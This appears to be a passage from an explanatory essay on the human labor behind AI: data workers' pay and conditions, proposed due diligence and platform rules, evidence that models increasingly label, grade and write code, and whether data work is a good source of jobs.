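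Scale AI, a large data vendor, told AFP that it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them abandon a task at any time and offers mental-health support. It also said its hourly rates match or exceed the local minimum wage. That may well be true, but workers who cannot get enough hours can still be poor, as the Egyptian figures suggest.

These cases don't show how common impersonation is, because researchers, reporters and prosecutors look for scandals and pass over products that work as advertised. The closest thing to a count comes from the investment firm MMC Ventures, which reviewed over 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe in 2019 and found evidence of AI in about 60 percent. Newspapers reported that the other 40 percent did not use AI, but those companies may have been running ordinary software rather than hiding human workers. Cases from 2019 or 2021 also can't establish what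 software can do today.

### What Tubaro would change

If data workers suffer because they are outside the lead firm, making them employees of a contractor will not be enough. Tubaro and colleagues therefore favor due diligence laws like France's, which make a lead firm responsible for labor and human rights along its supply chain, including suppliers abroad. Such a law would make it harder for companies to rely on vendors' "complete packages", because a company can hardly vouch for workers it knows nothing about. In their Latin American comparison, Tubaro and colleagues admit that companies and regulators have hesitated to apply these laws to technology, and they call for clearer standards.

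The French law would be hard to apply to a company like AIView, which had about 50 employees, because legislators wrote it for large multinationals. Tubaro and her co-authors recognize that the rules would need adapting for start-ups. Inspectors would also struggle to find the living rooms and cybercafés where people at the end of the supply chain work, and a nervous lead firm might drop its informal suppliers, leaving those workers without that work. Cost seems a smaller obstacle. Le Ludec and colleagues report that annotation makes up 1 to 5 percent of the cost of an AI project, so doubling what a start-up spends on it would add only 1 to 5 percent to the total. It is less certain that the workers would receive the extra money, since each intermediary takes a cut.

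Tubaro also wants labor standards for the platforms. Raymond and colleagues propose pay at or above the minimum wage, limits on clients' freedom to reject finished work, fairer counting of working time, and mediation when workers and clients disagree. In Egypt, the minimum wage rule might change little, given average hourly pay, but the other proposals address complaints from workers there. Raymond and colleagues also ask governments to count data workers in official statistics. Egypt's 2025 labor law does not mention platform workers.

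Her remaining demand is transparency, so that workers know what their tasks are for and the public knows how much of the work people do. She told Ouishare that her team had met workers who listened to users' conversations without having signed a confidentiality agreement, and she argues that protecting users' data has to start with supervising and protecting these workers. This may be her most politically promising argument, because far more voters talk to a voice assistant than do data work.

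## The case that machines are replacing this work, and the replies

All these remedies assume that companies will still need data workers in ten years. Automation optimists expect machines to take over most of the work, and they have much better evidence than they did when Tubaro, Casilli and Coville published their 2020 paper. The optimists address the general thesis that AI depends on human labor, without naming Tubaro.

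### Machines that label, grade and practice

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that AI is running out of things to learn from human data, and that future systems will learn mostly by acting and observing the results. If they are right, the need for AI preparation will shrink, because the software will produce its own training data.

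Models already do some of this work routinely, labeling examples for other models to learn from and grading answers. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that a model could compare pairs of answers against a list of written principles and so replace human judgments of which answer was less harmful. Nobody has to label or grade each attempt when a computer can check the result, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. The model tries many times, and the software rewards the attempts that succeed.

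Tubaro and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning was confined to areas such as games because it needs huge amounts of data, takes a long time to compute and doesn't generalize well. Companies have since learned to simulate much more than games. Mercor, an American company that recruits specialists to train AI, bought a start-up called Deeptune this year. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune's team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practice office work. People have to build these environments and decide what counts as success, but agents can then practice in them as often as the developer can afford.

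AI companies also use their models to help make the next ones. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, describes the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, in which the company says that its model Claude already helps generate and process training data and takes part in automated evaluations and safety audits. In Tubaro's terms, a machine is doing some of the preparation and verification.

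### Two tests of automated annotation

Two studies from 2026 give a better idea of how much human work is left. In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built at the AI company StepFun for correcting a model's answers. The annotator reads an answer up to the first mistake, then picks one of the model's 20 most likely alternatives or types a correction. The tool deletes the rest of the answer, and the model continues from the corrected text. StepFun has used the tool in about 132,000 annotation sessions. In the answers annotators accepted, the model had written 97.0 percent of the tokens (the fragments of text a language model works with). Annotators had picked 2.1 percent from the model's suggestions and typed 0.9 percent.

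The 97 percent figure is the machine's share of the text, not of the labor. In a small test with three annotators and 21 image-description prompts, the median prompt still took 330 seconds of human time, compared with 681 seconds when annotators edited the model's answer by hand. The difference in mean time was smaller, about 27 percent. Most of an annotator's effort presumably goes into reading and judging, which a count of typed tokens leaves out.

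Even so, a tool that halves the typical annotation time is a serious threat to annotators unless demand doubles. Yang and colleagues have also built a benchmark that tests whether models can find and correct the first error by themselves. A model that did this reliably could take over much of the judging too.

The other study concerns outlining medical images pixel by pixel, a task that Tubaro and colleagues thought people would move on to as computers became able to do simpler ones. Hu and Sharma (2026), in *Taurus*, label CT scans of the aorta, the body's largest artery. Conventional software draws the outlines, and then a language model reviews them, partly by answering multiple-choice questions such as which of three outlines best fits a swelling. The researchers hid the human labels in six public datasets and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the system reproduced them.

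On 38 test scans, the final version had a median score of 0.81 and cost $1.22 per scan. An AI agent that wrote its own labeling code scored 0.80 at $2.71. In 2020, Tubaro and colleagues put the price of segmenting a single image at a few dollars, and a CT scan contains many images. The comparison somewhat favors the machine, since the $1.22 covers only the language model and not the engineering. Hu and Sharma also studied earlier failures on the same scans before they designed the final version.

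Cheap machine labels may still be too poor to train on. Models that Hu and Sharma trained on labels from the first version of their method scored 0.70 on one dataset and 0.52 on another, while models trained on human labels scored 0.98 and 0.80. They have not repeated the experiment with their later, much better versions, but they write that experts still need to settle the labels before anyone trains on them.

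They also tested whether the language model could flag the scans that needed attention. It flagged the gross failures on two datasets, but on the other four its flags were at best somewhat better than chance. A doctor who checked only the flagged scans would miss most of the subtle errors. This is the study's most useful result for Tubaro's side, because a company can safely reduce human checking only if it knows which outputs to check.

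### Which parts of the 2020 argument have failed

The premise about reinforcement learning has clearly failed. So has the inference that growing data needs will increase demand for micro-work, because machines now supply much of that data. The argument about cost has also weakened, since software now produces many simple labels more cheaply than people do.

The claim that outputs always need checking has held up better. Even for Taurus, a system designed to automate annotation, the researchers want experts to judge the results. But when the output is a program that can be tested automatically, a computer can do most of the checking. People are harder to replace where nobody can write the test in advance, as with a legal argument or an unclear scan.

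### The market for expert trainers

Demand has moved in that direction. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors, and that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The recruits judge a model's answers in their own field or set tasks that expose its weaknesses.

The best figures for Mercor come from a financial document obtained by The Information, an American technology publication. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarizes them in Chinese. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that build AI models. Mercor passes on roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million for those six months. In November,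 investors valued the company at $20 billion.

Mercor's competitors are doing well too. PYMNTS's *Surge AI Reportedly Targeting $1 Billion in First-Ever Fundraise* cites a Reuters report that Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives $1.4 billion for 2025, which is hard to confirm because the company is privately owned. Snorkel AI, another supplier of training data, raised $350 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, 2026).

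The companies with the most capable models know better than anyone what those models can do unaided, and they are paying people more than before. This is the best reply to anyone who thinks human work is no longer needed. Foody, who runs Mercor, goes further and claims that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve, though he has a commercial interest in saying so because he sells that knowledge.

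Mercor's own plans are less reassuring for its contractors. 茄子 reports that the company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 percent in 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from a maximum of about 67. Their total pay could still rise if revenue grew fast enough. But Mercor evidently expects to sell more products or services that don't require an expert's time. Some researchers also think that practice environments like Deeptune's could replace human feedback in some settings.

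The move to experts also supports Tubaro's claim that AI companies need people, but not her link between that need and low pay. Casilli may be right that specialists are still a small minority of data workers, but they no longer account for a small part of the spending, since one company's contractors received $410 million in half a year.

### The labor that AI saves

Even if Tubaro is right about everything that goes into making AI, a model could still save far more work than it took to make. Tubaro and colleagues mention the debate over automation and jobs at the start of their paper, citing Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in support of predictions of job losses, and David Autor and James Bessen for the view that machines often complement workers.

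The paper is about the people who make AI, but its abstract also looks ahead to a future in which data technologies "do not replace human workforce". Interviews with people who circle tomatoes can't establish that prediction. Tubaro's later work is more careful, and the 2025 study of France, Madagascar and Venezuela leaves open whether AI will destroy jobs.

A simple formula helps to separate the two questions. The human time behind each use of an AI system is

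L/N + r·t

where L is the total labor that went into training the system, N is the number of times people use it, r is the share of outputs that someone reviews and t is the time each review takes.

In an invented example, a system drafts replies to insurance claims, a task that takes a person 10 minutes. Training it took a million hours of human work, and customers use it a billion times. The training labor comes to 3.6 seconds per reply, and reviewing each reply takes two minutes.

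| Share of replies reviewed | Training time per reply | Review time per reply | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6 seconds | 120 seconds | 123.6 seconds | 79% |
| 1% | 3.6 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 99% |

A million hours is a lot of data work, but it is spread over so many uses that the review rate matters much more. If people check every reply, they spend over 33 million hours on it, so Tubaro is right that verification grows with use and can easily exceed the work of preparation. Yet writing all the replies by hand would have taken about 167 million hours, so the system eliminates most of the writing work even though it creates a large new occupation of checking replies.

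If people reviewed every reply, the system would have to produce 7.5 million replies before it saved any labor, so a specialized product with few customers might never save any. The formula also leaves out the time people spend fixing the errors they find and the harm done by those they miss. Hu and Sharma's finding about warnings matters here because a company that reviews 1 percent of replies without knowing which are wrong will send out nearly all its mistakes. Also, not every automated reply replaces a human one, since companies may send many replies that they would never have paid a person to write.

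### Evidence from code and office jobs

Programming is the best place to look for these effects because AI companies use their own products heavily and report some results. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the prospectus that Montoro describes. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic says engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work. It doesn't define a contribution or say how much of the code is used without human changes.

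If engineers work about as many hours as before, each line of code now takes around a forty-fifth of the human time it once did. That probably exaggerates the gain, since 45 times as much code is unlikely to be 45 times as useful. But unless the exaggeration is enormous, people now do much less work per line.

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that about 88 percent of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. Anthropic counts who wrote the code, while DeepMind counts whether a person was involved at all, so both companies' figures could be true of the same program. In the terms of the formula, DeepMind's figure shows that engineers are still involved in most changes, but not how long they spend on each.

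The human share may be falling quickly. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research and development in August, up from practically nothing in February. Anthropic uses "led" to mean that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building new AI was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

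A defender of the thesis could point out that an engineer who reviews Claude's code is doing what Tubaro calls verification, because the engineer is checking an AI system's output. That is true, but it doesn't help the thesis much. If every professional who reads over a machine's draft counts as a data worker, AI will need data workers for as long as anyone looks at what it produces, and the claim no longer implies anything about poorly paid people in Antananarivo or Caracas.

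The labor savings are harder to find in employment statistics. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

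The researchers name AI only as a possible cause. Companies also hired many office workers just after the pandemic, and some may since have stopped hiring them. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if firms were using AI to avoid filling vacancies, and it would not show up in Casilli's figures on overall employment.

### Whether data work is a good source of jobs

Other critics accept that AI needs people but question whether this is bad news, as Tubaro thinks. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, argues in a report commissioned by Scale AI that data work is a valuable new source of jobs. Foody likewise says that Mercor has created "a new category of work" and has more than five million experts in its network. Both have an interest in this view, Oxford Economics through its client, but the argument is worth considering. People choose these tasks over the alternatives open to them, can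 often do them from home, and in some places earn more per hour than they would in other jobs.

Evidence from rich countries suggests that data workers earn little partly because they work few paid hours. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. The survey was small, and the union hopes to organize these workers, so it is no more neutral than the vendors that hire them. But $15 an hour is a poor wage in most American cities, even for someone who can get full-time work.

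Specialists earn more per hour, though not necessarily over a year. If Mercor had divided the $410 million equally among the five million people in its network, each would have received about $82 for the first half of 2026. Some must have earned a great deal, but many surely did no work, so being in the network is not the same as having a job. Even if only one in ten had worked, those who did would have averaged $820 for the six months.

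The work can also stop without warning. Meta suspended its dealings with Mercor after a security breach in the spring and had not resumed them by July, according to 茄子. Contractors on Meta projects could lose work over a breach they had no part in. Someone who has lost an office job and needs to pay the rent can't live with that risk the way a doctor who trains models on free evenings can.
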